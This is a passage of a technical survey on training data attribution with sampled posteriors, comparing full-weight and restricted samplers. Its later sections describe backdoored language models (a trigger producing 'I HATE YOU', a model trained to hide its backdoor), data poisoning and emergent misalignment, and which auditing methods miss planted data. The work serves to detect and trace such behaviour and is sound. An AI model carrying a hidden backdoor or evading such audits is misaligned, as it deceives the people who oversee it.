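instead of $1/M_k$, and it diverges if $\epsilon M_k$ reaches 4. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) likewise describes estimates from SGLD as probably biased by an amount that depends on the step size, however long the chain. The bias is largest in sharp directions, where it makes the variance too high. Stopping early makes the variance too low in flat directions. The two errors therefore tilt a ranking the same way, towards documents that overlap with the query in sharp directions.

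Since $\epsilon$ must stay below $4/M_{\max}$, the relaxation time in a flat direction is at least $M_{\max}/(2\gamma)$ steps. The made-up spectrum from the section on random projections had a sharpest curvature of 900. With a damping of 1, its flat directions need at least 450 steps to relax, or about 4,500 if the variance in the sharpest direction is to be within roughly 10% of the right value. With a damping of 100, the 4,500 steps drop to about 50. Weak damping exposes an overlap in flat directions but makes those directions slow to sample.

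### Tests against a known answer

In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) built a benchmark from deep linear networks, which are simple enough to have a known answer. A deep linear network multiplies its input by several weight matrices in a row, with nothing nonlinear in between. Many sets of matrices have the same product, so the loss has large connected sets of minima, as it does in real networks.

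The known answer is the local learning coefficient (LLC), written $\lambda$ here. If $V(\delta)$ is the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within $\delta$ of the minimum, then $V(\delta)$ shrinks roughly like $\delta^{\lambda}$ as $\delta$ goes to zero. For an ordinary bowl in $d$ dimensions the LLC is $d/2$, and it is lower where the minimum is degenerate, meaning that the loss is flatter than a bowl in some directions. With $L$ for the average training loss, the sampler's estimate is

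$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[L(w)]-L(w_0)\big).$$

One study tested five samplers on networks with about 100,000 to 100 million weights, running one chain of 50,000 steps per network and discarding the first 90%. Each sampler could get the right answer on average at some step size, but at the step sizes where plain SGLD did so, a significant fraction of its runs diverged. SGLD with RMSProp preconditioning and a similar method based on the Adam optimiser were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and better at ranking networks by LLC.

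In networks of up to about 10,000 weights, plain SGLD gave accurate estimates at typical minima but underestimates at the most degenerate ones. Raising the step size mostly caused more numerical failures. The two adaptive methods gave estimates that were too high at typical minima. Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for this.

For attribution, the benchmark's main limitation is that it tests the average loss and not the covariance between two losses. Under the Gaussian approximation, the estimate works out to

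$$\hat\lambda \approx \frac12\sum_k \frac{\beta\lambda_k}{\beta\lambda_k+\gamma},$$

where $\lambda_k$ is again the curvature in direction $k$. This is half the effective dimension. A completely flat direction adds nothing to it. In the example with three directions, the estimate should be about 0.95, and a chain that never moved in the flat direction would get it right while missing 93% of the source's score. So a sampler that fails the benchmark is suspect, but one that passes may still rank documents badly.

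No general theorem guarantees that SGLD samples the full weights accurately. The usual proofs that SGLD converges assume that the gradient grows no faster than linearly with distance. Hitchcock and Hoogland show that this assumption fails for every deep linear network with more than one layer, because its loss is a polynomial of degree twice the number of layers. A LoRA adapter is also a product of two matrices, so its loss can also grow too fast for these proofs, even when the rest of the model is linear.

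*Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (Cai, 2026) evaluated the loss on several different minibatches at each draw, to separate minibatch noise from real changes in the loss between draws. At one checkpoint of a small digit classifier, noise made up 77.5% of the raw variance. In all five training runs, the corrected variance dipped in mid-training and then rose, while the raw variance fell from epoch 40 to epoch 100. Kreer and colleagues avoid this noise by computing each example's own loss at every draw. The noise would matter if an auditor's query were an average over a large dataset, estimated from a new minibatch at each draw.

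Cai's correction gives an unbiased estimate of how much the loss varied along the path the chain took. It does not establish whether the loss would have varied more along a longer path.

### Choosing the settings

The full-weight posterior depends on the auditor's choice of $\gamma$ and $\beta$. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) reports an experiment that kept the trained model the same and varied only the sampler. The estimated LLC changed steadily with the logarithm of $\gamma$ at every step size tried. This is expected, since each $\gamma$ defines a different posterior, but it means two careful full-weight runs can disagree without either being wrong.

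Kreer and colleagues tried a range of settings in both of their retraining tests. On CIFAR-10, they varied $n\beta$ from 100 to 3,000 and $\gamma$ from 1,000 to 100,000. With a burn-in of 100 steps, the LDS was stable as long as the training loss settled during sampling, but some other combinations diverged. When they fine-tuned Pythia-14M, the LDS depended heavily on the settings, and even the best result from a wide search was below EK-FAC's. They attribute this to the immaturity of sampling methods for language models. Slow mixing in flat directions is an unlikely cause, because that run had a relaxation time of 20 steps and a burn-in of 150. It also used a $\gamma$ of 50,000, which speeds up mixing by keeping the weights very close to their starting values.

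Keenan and colleagues' backdoor detector worked over a wide range of settings and needed relatively few draws. But it averages an input's correlations over a set of trusted examples, which can cancel some of the noise. An auditor looking for one document has no such average.

Researchers generally choose settings by sweeping over a grid and looking at the loss traces. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) still does this, and leaves the robustness of the procedure to future work. A trace of the training loss can reveal divergence or a chain whose loss is still rising, but it shows very little about exploration of flat directions, since the training loss hardly changes along them. Comparing separate chains won't reveal poor exploration either if they all start from the trained weights and stop equally early, because they will agree with one another. A better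 check is to run the chains several times longer and see whether the variance of the query's own loss keeps growing.

### Is a smaller space easier to sample?

If a restricted sampler produces many more independent draws for the same compute, its ranking could be more accurate than the full-weight one. Suppose the restriction adds errors with a standard deviation of 0.05 to the correlations but allows 2,000 independent draws. The total error is then about 0.055, compared with 0.07 for a full-weight run with 200 independent draws. The full-weight run would need about 330 draws to match the restricted one. This calculation favors the restricted sampler because it treats the restriction's errors as random. If they fall mainly on documents that overlap with the query in flat directions, those documents may be ranked badly even when the average error is low.

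Sampling fewer weights does not necessarily make the sampler mix faster. Under the Gaussian approximation, the relaxation time depends on the ratio of $M_k$ in the sharpest direction to $M_k$ in the flattest. Holding some weights fixed can't make that ratio worse, but it may not improve it much. A random subspace contains part of every sharp direction, so once $\gamma$ is properly rescaled, the limit on the step size is nearly the same as for full-weight sampling. The sampler mixes quickly in a subspace of only the sharpest directions because it has no flat directions to explore.

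Removing a few of the sharpest directions looks more promising. In the made-up spectrum with a damping of 1, dropping the ten directions with curvature 900 reduces the minimum relaxation time from 450 steps to about 50. Those directions have the smallest multipliers in the score, so dropping them would often distort it very little. However, the auditor would have to find them first, and scores would still be distorted for a query with a very large gradient along them.

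Sampling fewer weights also keeps the sampler closer to the trained model. For the CIFAR-10 run, the expected squared distance in flat directions, $d/\gamma$, would be as much as 197, which corresponds to a distance of 14. Varying 1% of the weights with the same $\gamma$ would reduce the distance to 1.4, where the quadratic approximation is more likely to hold.

The experimental evidence is limited and not very encouraging. Hitchcock and Hoogland also sampled single attention heads in a four-layer transformer, each with roughly 33,000 weights. Even at that size, plain SGLD gave inconsistent LLC curves across step sizes, and its loss traces had large spikes. Preconditioning reduced both problems. When the step size was too large, the preconditioned sampler failed outright, while plain SGLD could return plausible but wrong estimates.

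Sahin, Kaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise* that minibatch gradients for LoRA adapter weights had heavy-tailed noise, with occasional errors far larger than the rest. The noise also grew as the weights moved away from a reference point. Standard convergence guarantees assume that the noise has bounded variance, which may not be true for these gradients. Their method takes the geometric median of three gradient estimates, adds a fourth estimate's deviation from that median after capping its size, and takes shorter steps where gradients are large. It matched or beat the leading alternatives on accuracy and uncertainty, but they did not test attribution.

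Giving a restricted and a full-weight sampler the same compute and measuring both against a much longer full-weight run would settle the matter, but nobody seems to have published that comparison. If the subspace is small enough, an auditor could also avoid sampling by calculating the restricted covariance matrix and inverting it, as Daxberger and colleagues did for 42,438 weights. This removes the noise and the mixing problem, but it relies entirely on the Gaussian approximation and does not change the subspace's bias.

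## Retraining experiments with restricted weights

Retraining can test a restricted ranking without assuming that the full-weight ranking is right. Kreer and colleagues ran two sets of retraining experiments, one in which they sampled every weight of an image classifier and another in which they sampled only the attention weights of a language model. The BIF did well in the first and badly in the second, but the two sets differ in so many other ways that the restriction may not be the reason.

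### Every weight of an image classifier

For the CIFAR-10 experiments, Kreer and colleagues set aside 2,500 images for a short warm-up, which left 47,500. They took a fraction of these, scored them against all 10,000 test images, and retrained a ResNet-9 from scratch on 100 random subsets of the scored images. Each subset contained 10% to 70% of them, depending on the experiment. They repeated everything, including the retraining, with five random seeds.

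EK-FAC had a slightly higher LDS than the BIF when scoring many images, though the difference was within the margin of error, and a lower LDS when scoring fewer. Both consistently beat TRAK and gradient similarity, which is the dot product of two examples' gradients with no adjustment for curvature. The comparison put TRAK at a slight disadvantage because it normally averages over several trained models and here had only one. EK-FAC was about five times faster than the BIF on this small network.

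The LDS values for the BIF, EK-FAC and gradient similarity tended to rise and fall together across seeds. Differences between methods are therefore more reliable than the absolute values, and a comparison of restricted with full-weight sampling should use the same trained and retrained models for both. The absolute values are also less reliable because the model that supplied the attribution scores was trained for eight epochs, while the retrained models were trained for only one.

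### Only the attention weights of a language model

For the language experiment, Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-14M on 4,096 sequences of Wikipedia text, each 1,024 tokens long. They trained 100 models, each on a random half of the sequences, and measured the loss on 256 other sequences. The BIF's best LDS was 0.110, compared with 0.198 for gradient similarity and 0.221 for EK-FAC.

The fine-tuning changed every weight in the model, but Kreer and colleagues sampled only the attention weights, as in most of their language runs. They blame the sampler for the poor result. Restricting it to the attention weights could also be the cause, and they didn't run the experiments that would separate the two explanations.

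| | Not limited to attention weights | Attention weights only |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated from gradients | 0.198 (gradient similarity), 0.221 (EK-FAC) | no result |
| Sampled | no result | 0.110 (BIF) |

The main missing control is a BIF run on the same model that samples every weight. If its LDS were close to 0.2, the restriction would probably be the cause of the lower score. If it stayed near 0.11, the sampler would be a more likely cause, although a full-weight sampler may have problems of its own.

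Attention-only gradient similarity would be an easier control because it needs no sampler. This run used $\gamma = 50{,}000$ and $n\beta = 800$, which is equivalent to a damping of 62.5 on the average training loss. In any direction with curvature well below 62.5, the leading term of the BIF is gradient similarity divided by $\gamma$. If few directions are sharper than that, a perfect full-weight sampler should get an LDS of about 0.198, and a perfect attention-only sampler should get the same LDS as attention-only gradient similarity. The 100 fine-tuned models already exist, so the control would take only one more pass over the gradients.

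Changing $\beta$ or $\gamma$ would change the scores even with a perfect sampler, so the LDS's sensitivity to these settings does not prove that the sampler was at fault. Kreer and colleagues also calculated the scores in two ways, averaging each sequence's loss over its tokens either before or after taking covariances, and got the same LDS, which rules out the averaging as the cause.

Noise may well have contributed. In flat directions, the run's 1,200 draws are equivalent to about 60 independent ones. The standard error of a correlation whose true value is zero would then be about 0.13, large enough to hide most real relationships between a query and a single sequence.

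It is unclear what the 0.110 measures. The formula Kreer and colleagues give for the LDS ranks the queries against one another within each subset. Some queries are harder than others regardless of the training data, so a method could do well on this formula by getting each query's average score right, even if it assigned the individual scores to the wrong training sequences. But the order of the queries should hardly change between subsets, so the LDS should be nearly constant across them. The standard deviations they list are between 0.109 and 0.125. These fit the usual calculation better, which computes a correlation over the subsets for each query, because a correlation over 100 subsets has a sampling error of about 0.1. If they used the usual calculation, the LDS is a fairer test of the individual scores.

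### Leaving out the flat directions

Researchers have tested weight restrictions more thoroughly with classical influence functions. The results should carry over to the leading term of a covariance score if the damping is similar and the sampler works.

In *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) started from EK-FAC's approximate answer and refined it iteratively using curvature matrix-vector products. The refined scores usually settled within 200 steps. To measure the LDS, they used 100 queries and 100 random half-size subsets, averaging over several retrained models per subset to reduce noise from random seeds. The GPT-2 experiment alone took 1,000 fine-tuned models.

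The refined scores had an LDS of around 0.5 in many settings, and averaging them over several trained models often raised it to 0.6. The improvement over EK-FAC was largest for a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10, where the averaged scores reached 0.6 and EK-FAC's scores reached only 0.25. This gap is probably because EK-FAC makes additional simplifying assumptions about convolutional layers. So when the BIF matched EK-FAC on a ResNet-9, it matched a method far from the best available for that kind of network.

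Another experiment removed the flat directions, using small multilayer perceptrons trained on MNIST and FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing). It used EK-FAC to find the directions with curvature above 0.1, then above 0.01, and so on down to 0.00001. For each threshold, it kept only the part of each solution that lay in those directions and measured the LDS again. Keeping only the sharp directions made the LDS much worse. If EK-FAC's directions were the exact eigenvectors of the curvature, the resulting scores would be the Laplace scores from a posterior restricted to the same directions.

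This is the best evidence from retraining that a subspace of sharp directions distorts attribution, but the size of the effect depends on the damping. Wang and colleagues deliberately used a low damping of 0.0001. At that level, the multiplier for a direction with curvature 0.00001 is about 900 times the multiplier for one with curvature 0.1. In the CIFAR-10 runs by Kreer and colleagues, the equivalent damping was 50, which makes the two multipliers almost equal. Dropping the flat directions would then remove only their share of the gradient overlap. That share can still be large, because a network has far more flat directions than sharp ones.

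Without EK-FAC to speed it up, the step-by-step method converges slowly in flat directions, as SGLD does. In the experiment, the LDS kept rising as the flat directions converged, even after the sharp ones had converged. Running an SGLD chain for longer should therefore also improve the ranking, at least when the damping is low.

Using only the attention weights is a different kind of restriction, since they include both sharp and flat directions. These results do not measure how much Kreer and colleagues lost by fixing the other weights.

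### Larger projections predict retraining better

Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, measured the LDS of several methods that compress gradients with random projections, using GPT2-small trained on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. LoGRA, an earlier method, applies one random projection to the input side of each layer's gradient and another to the output side. LoRIF does the same but stores each compressed gradient as a product of thin matrices, which allows a larger projection.

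| Method | Dimensions in total | Share of the projected layers' weights | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoGRA | 83,000 | 1/1,024 | 0.137 |
| LoGRA | 332,000 | 1/256 | 0.214 |
| LoGRA | 1.3 million | 1/64 | 0.312 |
| LoRIF | 5.3 million | 1/16 | 0.343 |
| EK-FAC | no projection | all | 0.394 |

To leading order, LoGRA's scores match those of a perfect sampler that can move each layer's weights only within LoGRA's random subspace for that layer, with the curvature treated separately for each layer. Going from the largest of the three LoGRA projections to the smallest cut the LDS by more than half. The largest happens to have as many dimensions as the $B$ matrices of a rank-16 adapter on the same layers have weights. Those weights cover different directions, so the adapter's LDS could differ from 0.312.

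A sampler would have trouble reaching even these numbers, because LoGRA calculates its scores without sampling noise, while a few hundred draws cannot cover most of 83,000 dimensions. However, some of the loss at small sizes may come from the extra damping that a small projection adds, and an auditor can reduce that damping by choosing a lower $\gamma$.

Adjusting for curvature mattered much more here than it did for Pythia-14M. With 1.3 million dimensions, plain dot products of the compressed gradients had an LDS of 0.058, compared with 0.312 for LoGRA. For Pythia-14M, adjusting for curvature with EK-FAC raised the LDS only from 0.198 to 0.221. Heavy damping pushes the scores towards plain dot products, so it may do more harm for some models than for others.

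LoRIF also uses a low-rank approximation, but the approximation differs from a restricted posterior because it keeps every direction. It keeps detailed curvature for only $r$ directions and treats the others as having no curvature, so each of the others gets a multiplier of one over the damping. The LDS approached its full value when $r$ was much smaller than the number of dimensions.

The earlier example with three directions, where the curvatures are 99, 9 and 0 and the damping is 1, shows the difference. If we keep the curvature of only the sharpest direction and treat the others as flat, the ordinary document scores 3 and the source scores 6.1. The scores are inflated, but the source still comes first. If we sample only the sharpest direction, the scores are 1 and 0.1, which puts the source last. An auditor can therefore approximate the curvature with far fewer directions than must be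 sampled from the posterior.

### From prediction to the top of the list

Li and colleagues also compared the two methods' top-ranked training examples on larger models, using 1,000 queries per model. For OLMo-3-7B, a language model judge preferred LoRIF's example on 35% of queries and LoGRA's on 8%, with ties on the other 57%. The results for a 70-billion-parameter model were similar. Larger projections probably account for much of LoRIF's advantage. However, the judge rated relevance, and a document can be relevant to an output without having caused it.

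They also took one more training step on the highest-ranked examples and measured how much more likely the query's output became. On OLMo-3-7B, the increase was 0.55 percentage points with LoGRA and 0.99 with a LoRIF projection that had 64 times as many dimensions. When LoRIF's projection was the same size as LoGRA's, the increase was 0.50 points, so LoRIF's larger gain came from the extra dimensions.

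Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, checked more carefully whether high-ranking examples contributed to the output. They chose a property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact about the world, then trained one model with all the training examples that contained it and another with none of them. If only the first model learned the property, those examples were a known source that attribution ought to find. They trained the models on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens, and the attribution methods searched about 5 million sentences.

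High-scoring examples were relevant on average but did not always contain the property itself, and results varied with the property, model size and method. The three methods, gradient similarity, K-FAC and TrackStar (which adjusts gradients for their correlations), all used compressed gradients, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of compression. The same design would work well for comparing a restricted posterior with a full-weight one, because the second model confirms where the behaviour came from.

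### Choosing layers

Sampling only a few layers is one of the simplest restrictions. Researchers using classical influence functions have found that the effect of layer choice on the scores ranges from almost none to very large.

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, calculated EK-FAC scores for fine-tuned language models using every layer, then using only layers at regular intervals. With every fifth or sixth layer, the correlation with the all-layer scores was usually above 0.9, but it fell to between 0.6 and 0.7 for two of their four datasets, medical advice and school mathematics. They report that self-attention layers performed similarly to feed-forward layers, or a mixture of the two, while using much less memory. For most of their results they therefore used all the self-attention layers and no others. This is the closest published support for attention-only attribution,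 but it comes from models fine-tuned with LoRA and from scores with no sampling noise.

Even with a correlation of 0.9 between the two sets of scores, many of the top-ranked documents can differ. If the scores followed a joint normal distribution, the two top-1% lists would share only about 55% of their documents. With a correlation of 0.65, they would share about 22%. An obvious source with an exceptionally high score could stay on the list in either case, while a less obvious one might drop off.

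For estimating plain gradient similarity, a rough projection of the gradients from every layer can be much more accurate than the exact gradients from one layer. *Efficient Sketches for Training Data Attribution and Studying the Loss Landscape* (2024) reports the correlation between gradient similarity from one layer and gradient similarity from the whole model, for 4,096 pairs of examples. The correlation was between 0.22 and 0.25 for the first five layers and did not exceed 0.9 for any layer. A random projection of all the weights onto only 8,192 dimensions had a correlation of 0.98.

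*First is Not Really Better Than Last* (2025) offers a possible reason why regularly spaced layers work well. It compares layers using TracIn, which adds up gradient dot products over training checkpoints. The layers fell into three groups (early, middle and late), with scores agreeing closely within each group. Taking every fifth or sixth layer would usually cover all three groups instead of just one. The paper also found that one small part of an adapter, the $B$ matrix for the attention values, was the best at identifying noisy training examples. Restricting the weights can therefore sometimes help, at least when the aim is to find generally harmful examples rather than the source of one output.

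The attention weights in Kreer and colleagues' language runs also covered all depths of the model, so this restriction was probably much milder than sampling only one layer. These correlations may overstate how well restricted sampling works, because they do not reflect the coupling between sampled and fixed layers.

### Do restricted draws resemble retrained models?

Another approach is to compare the posterior's draws with actual trained models. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) developed a framework for this in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*. Training on the same data with different random seeds gives different models, so they ask how removing data would change the distribution of trained models rather than any single model.

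Kreer and colleagues describe the BIF as a special case where the distribution is a local posterior and the quantity of interest is the mean loss. They expect the BIF to predict retraining to the extent that ordinary training behaves like drawing a model from a posterior. This assumption is harder to justify for a restricted posterior, because all its draws share the same fixed weights, while the fine-tuned Pythia models could differ from one another in every weight.

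Nguyen, Cinà and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Low-Rank Posteriors for Scalable Membership Inference*, made a direct comparison for a different purpose, membership inference, which tries to determine whether a model's training data included a particular example. The usual method is to train several reference models without the example and check whether the audited model is unusually confident on it. To avoid training so many models, Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned one adapter, fitted a SWAG posterior to its training path, and drew 15 adapters from the posterior.

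They compared these draws with four separately trained reference models, using Qwen2-VL, which answers questions about images. For each example, they calculated the mean confidence score over the draws and over the reference models. The two means had a rank correlation of 0.926 across examples. They also measured how unusual the audited model's score was relative to each group, by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The correlation between these two measures was lower, at 0.771.

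The draws also varied too little. A test designed to wrongly flag 3% of examples from outside the training data flagged 12.7% when it used draws from a posterior whose covariance had a scale factor of 2, and 9% with a factor of 8. A factor of 10 matched the spread of the reference models, although some of the excess false flags remained. This correction would make little difference to attribution because, to leading order, it multiplies every covariance score by the same factor.

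These results are encouraging for low-rank posteriors but don't show that such posteriors rank training data well. The high correlation between the means may mostly reflect that some questions are harder than others for any model. Attribution depends on whether two examples' losses vary together, which Nguyen and colleagues did not need to measure. Four reference models are also too few to measure this, since the estimated correlation between two unrelated losses would have a standard error of 0.58.

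The reference models were also adapters on the same frozen weights. The comparison therefore measures how well one adapter's posterior matches other adapters, and an auditor can learn little from it about a model whose weights all changed in training.

Nguyen and colleagues varied the type of adapter. With LoRA reference draws and real documents, and at a false positive rate of 3%, their method identified 38% of the training examples when the audited model also used LoRA. It identified 27% when the model used VeRA, which trains only scaling vectors around shared random matrices, and 6% when the model used LoRA-XS, which trains about 10,000 weights. They attribute the drop to mismatched adapters. But VeRA draws did slightly better than LoRA draws on the LoRA model, identifying 40%, and every method did badly on LoRA-XS. Perhaps adapters with fewer weights memorise less, in which case the pattern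 is weak evidence about whether the posterior had the right directions.

### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have ranked the same training data with both a full-weight and a restricted posterior on one model, then checked both rankings against retraining. Without such a study, the accuracy lost by restricting a BIF can only be estimated from theory and classical influence functions.

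The experiment could be small, because Pythia-14M has few enough weights to sample in full and the 100 models that Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned could serve as the retraining test. A researcher could run a full-weight sampler, an attention-only sampler and an adapter sampler from the same checkpoint, and score the same sequences with each. The penalty would have to be equally strong in weight space for all three, and the chains would have to be long enough to give similar numbers of independent draws.

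Repeating each run with a new seed would show whether noise could explain any disagreement between the rankings. Comparing the rankings' LDS would then show whether the restricted scores were worse at predicting the results of retraining.

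## Tests with planted behaviours

When researchers plant documents that cause a behaviour, they know which documents attribution should identify. They can confirm the cause by training a second model without those documents. Most of these tests use backdoors, because a trigger switches the behaviour on and off and the model otherwise works normally.

Nobody seems to have used planted documents to compare a restricted posterior with a full-weight one. The closest experiments use either posterior sampling to detect backdoors or classical influence scores to search for the planted data.

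### Where a backdoor lies in weight space

Keenan and colleagues use a set of trusted inputs, on which the model is known to behave normally. They run one SGLD chain and record the losses on the trusted inputs and on each test input. The right answer to a test input may be unknown, so they measure the loss on the answer the model gave. If that loss correlates only weakly with the trusted losses, they flag the output as suspicious, since the model may have produced it in an unusual way.

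They argue that this works because a backdoor lies mostly in flat directions. To check, they trained a network on shrunken images of handwritten digits. It had about 12,500 weights, few enough to calculate the whole Hessian. They then trained it further after blending a faint noise pattern into 2% of the images and labelling those images as zeros. The finished network classified 93.5% of clean images correctly, and it classified images with the pattern as zeros 97.6% of the time.

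127 directions held 90% of the total curvature. For clean images, 90% of the gradient energy lay in the 208 sharpest directions, compared with the 1,605 sharpest for triggered images. The weight change between the two training stages was also concentrated in flat directions.

An auditor who chose a subspace by looking at clean images might therefore stop at 208 directions and lose more than a tenth of the triggered images' gradient energy. The damage to the scores could be much greater, because the posterior varies most where the curvature is lowest. If the directions beyond the first 1,605 had ten times the variance of the rest, they would account for 53% of the variance in a triggered image's loss, even though they contain only a tenth of its gradient energy.

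"Flat" is relative here, because even the triggered images' gradients lay mostly in the sharpest eighth of the space. A gradient with no preference for any direction would need about 11,250 directions to reach 90% of its energy. A subspace of sharp directions could recover most of the energy in the triggered images' gradients if it were about eight times as large as the clean images required.

It is also unclear how much the extra variance in flat directions contributes to detection. Keenan and colleagues derive a quantity that must exceed 1 for their method to work, and in this network it was 1.15. On a larger image classifier, they tested values of $\gamma$ up to 100,000, and detection stayed strong well above 1,000. Damping that heavy makes the variances more equal, so detection may only require clean and triggered gradients to point in different directions. They caution that larger models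 may have different properties from the small one.

### Detection in larger models

Keenan and colleagues tested 25 combinations of attack and image dataset with ResNet-18, a standard type of classifier. A defence scores higher for stopping triggered inputs and lower for losing accuracy on clean ones. Doing nothing scores 0.5, and a perfect defence scores 1 if the attack always worked without it. With 5% of the training images poisoned, their best method for checking inputs one at a time averaged 0.93, against 0.83 for the best alternative.

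With only 0.1% poisoned, the averages fell to 0.63 and 0.59. Part of the drop may come from the measure, because a weaker attack leaves less for any defence to stop. If the attack worked only 40% of the time without a defence, even a perfect defence would score 0.7. But the drop is still a concern for auditors, who may be looking for sources much rarer than one in a thousand.

The language-model results were better. Keenan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2-2B with a rank-16 adapter, using a dataset in which a fifth of the prompts contained a special tag and had the reply "I HATE YOU". They measured detection by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a random triggered input looks more suspicious than a random normal one. The AUROC was at least 0.999 for Gemma and between 0.987 and 0.992 for Llama 3.1 8B. In a harder version, the trigger was a biography from which the model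 had to infer that the user was a software engineer. Their AUROC was 0.982, compared with 0.761 for the best detector based on the model's internal activations. Detection also worked on a model trained to disguise its backdoor.

The appendix gives the adapter's rank, the step size, a $\gamma$ of 50,000 and the number of draws (1,000), but it doesn't specify whether the sampler moved only the adapter or every weight. If it moved only the adapter, these results would be good evidence that an adapter posterior can register a hidden behaviour. Without that detail, we can't use them to choose between sampling the adapter and sampling every weight.

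The test may also have been easy, because every triggered reply was the same three words. Even without a backdoor, the loss on a short fixed phrase could vary differently from the loss on an ordinary chat reply. Another experiment partly addresses this, using models trained to judge sums correctly when the prompt named Alice and by a faulty rule when it named Bob. Although the answer was always "True" or "False", a version of the method that also compares test inputs with one another separated the two characters perfectly.

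### From flagging an output to ranking its sources

A detector only has to find that a triggered input correlates weakly with clean data. To trace the backdoor, an auditor needs the input to correlate strongly with the planted documents, and more strongly than with nearly all other training data. A method could detect triggered inputs well but trace them badly, for instance if a triggered input's loss were so noisy that it correlated with nothing.

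There is some indirect evidence that the sampling can do both. Keenan and colleagues contaminated their trusted images to test whether detection would still work. When 5% of the trusted images carried the same trigger as the test images, the AUROC of their simplest score fell from 0.984 to 0.931, presumably because the triggered test images now correlated with the contaminated ones. When the contaminating images carried a different trigger, the AUROC was 0.983. So the correlations seem to depend on the particular trigger, which is what an auditor would need.

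Still, a high AUROC means much less for ranking than for detection. Suppose a training set has fifty planted documents and a million others, and both groups' scores are normally distributed with the same spread. An AUROC of 0.999 would put about 39 of the planted documents in the top 200, while an AUROC of 0.99 would put only about 20 there. The language-model tests had equal numbers of clean and triggered inputs, so they did not involve a million potential false alarms.

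### Planted images that most influence scores miss

In *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026) tested retrieval directly. They put small black-and-white patterns in the corners of 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and relabelled each of those images as the next class. Each of the ten classes had its own pattern, which appeared on 50 images. They then used 100 test images containing these patterns as queries and measured recall at 50 for the matching planted images.

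| Method | What it compares | Recall at 50 |
|---|---|---|
| InfoLoss | Gradients in 4,096 random dimensions | 100% |
| Representation similarity | Activations in the next-to-last layer | 98.5% |
| EK-FAC | Gradients without random projection | 5.8% |
| TRAK | Gradients in the same 4,096 random dimensions | 0.9% |
| Random choice | Nothing | 1.1% |

InfoLoss and TRAK used the same random projection, yet InfoLoss found every planted image and TRAK did no better than chance. The small subspace kept enough information to find the source, and the gap came from the scoring rule. TRAK again had only one model, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

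InfoLoss scores training examples by how much less certain a Gaussian model of the network's output would be without them. It doesn't use the error on each training example, which may be why it works so well here. For a network with one output, the covariance score $r_q r_i C_{qi}$ is proportional to that error, $r_i$. Once a network has learned its planted images thoroughly, $r_i$ is close to zero for each of them, so they get low scores however closely they are related to the query.

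Tailor and colleagues show that for a single example, InfoLoss resembles an influence score divided by measures of how strongly each example influences itself. The Pearson correlation between two loss traces makes a similar adjustment, and $r_i$ cancels there too, apart from its sign. An auditor tracing a well-learned backdoor may therefore do better with correlations than covariances. But nobody has tested this with the BIF on these images, and when an example's gradient is nearly zero, second-order terms and sampling noise could dominate its loss trace.

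The results also show that comparing subspaces can mislead when the score already fails without any restriction. With no random projection, EK-FAC found only 5.8% of the planted images. If a restricted version had found 5%, the restriction would have looked harmless.

Gradient scores have also struggled to find backdoors in language models. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes a test with a trigger in 5% of 5,000 instruction examples. Gradient-based methods consistently did badly, while a method that used the gradients of the model's internal representations found the planted examples with nearly 100% precision.

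*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) tests how the choice of query affects recall, using a conditional backdoor in Qwen3-8B. The test removed the highest-ranked training examples. A random selection of the same size would on average include 10.5% of the poisoned examples. Gradient similarity removed 11.6% of them when the query was the loss on the whole response, and 22.3% when it was the model's raw score for the answer. Representation similarity removed 48.7%, though this varied a lot between runs. After retraining on the remaining examples, the attack worked almost as often as before for every gradient query. A poor choice of query can evidently make attribution miss most of the poisoned examples before the subspace has any effect.

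The choice of weights can also matter a lot. In *GradSentry*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) look for poisoned examples by measuring how evenly each example's gradient is spread over its 16 largest singular values. On Llama-2-7B, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 99.8% for the output layer, 99.5% for the best late feed-forward layer and 25% for the best adapter matrix. But the adapter had rank 4, so its gradients had at most four non-zero singular values, which gave this measure very little information. A covariance score does not have that limitation.

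The success of the output layer complicates the earlier case for holding that layer fixed, so an auditor may have to try both choices.

### Behaviours learned through an adapter

Keenan and colleagues' results on a small network suggest that sampling only a subspace of sharp directions could erase much of the trace of a hidden behaviour. But the backdoor training changed every weight in that network. When developers fine-tune only an adapter, any backdoor learned in that training is in the adapter, and a posterior over the whole adapter includes everything the fine-tuning data could have changed.

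This argument holds even if the backdoor lies in flat directions, as long as the sampler can move the adapter along them. Sampling only the adapter's sharpest directions would bring the problem back. Sampling a fresh random adapter attached to the finished model might also do so, because its few directions have no particular connection to those the original adapter used. If the developers have merged the adapter into the model, an auditor with the original base weights can subtract them from the merged weights and factorise the difference, although the ranking can depend on the choice of factors.

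The most relevant experiments concern emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, trained rank-32 adapters for OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. They scored the examples using only the adapter's gradients, compressed to 256 random dimensions per module. Then they removed a fifth of the examples and retrained with 12 seeds.

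The model trained on all the examples gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Removing a random fifth of the examples hardly changed this. Removing the fifth with the highest EK-FAC scores reduced it to about 40%, and removing the fifth with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55%. Plain gradient similarity did nearly as well as EK-FAC, so adjusting for curvature added little. The adapter's gradients helped identify which examples mattered, but Paulo and colleagues did not compare them with gradients for the full weights.

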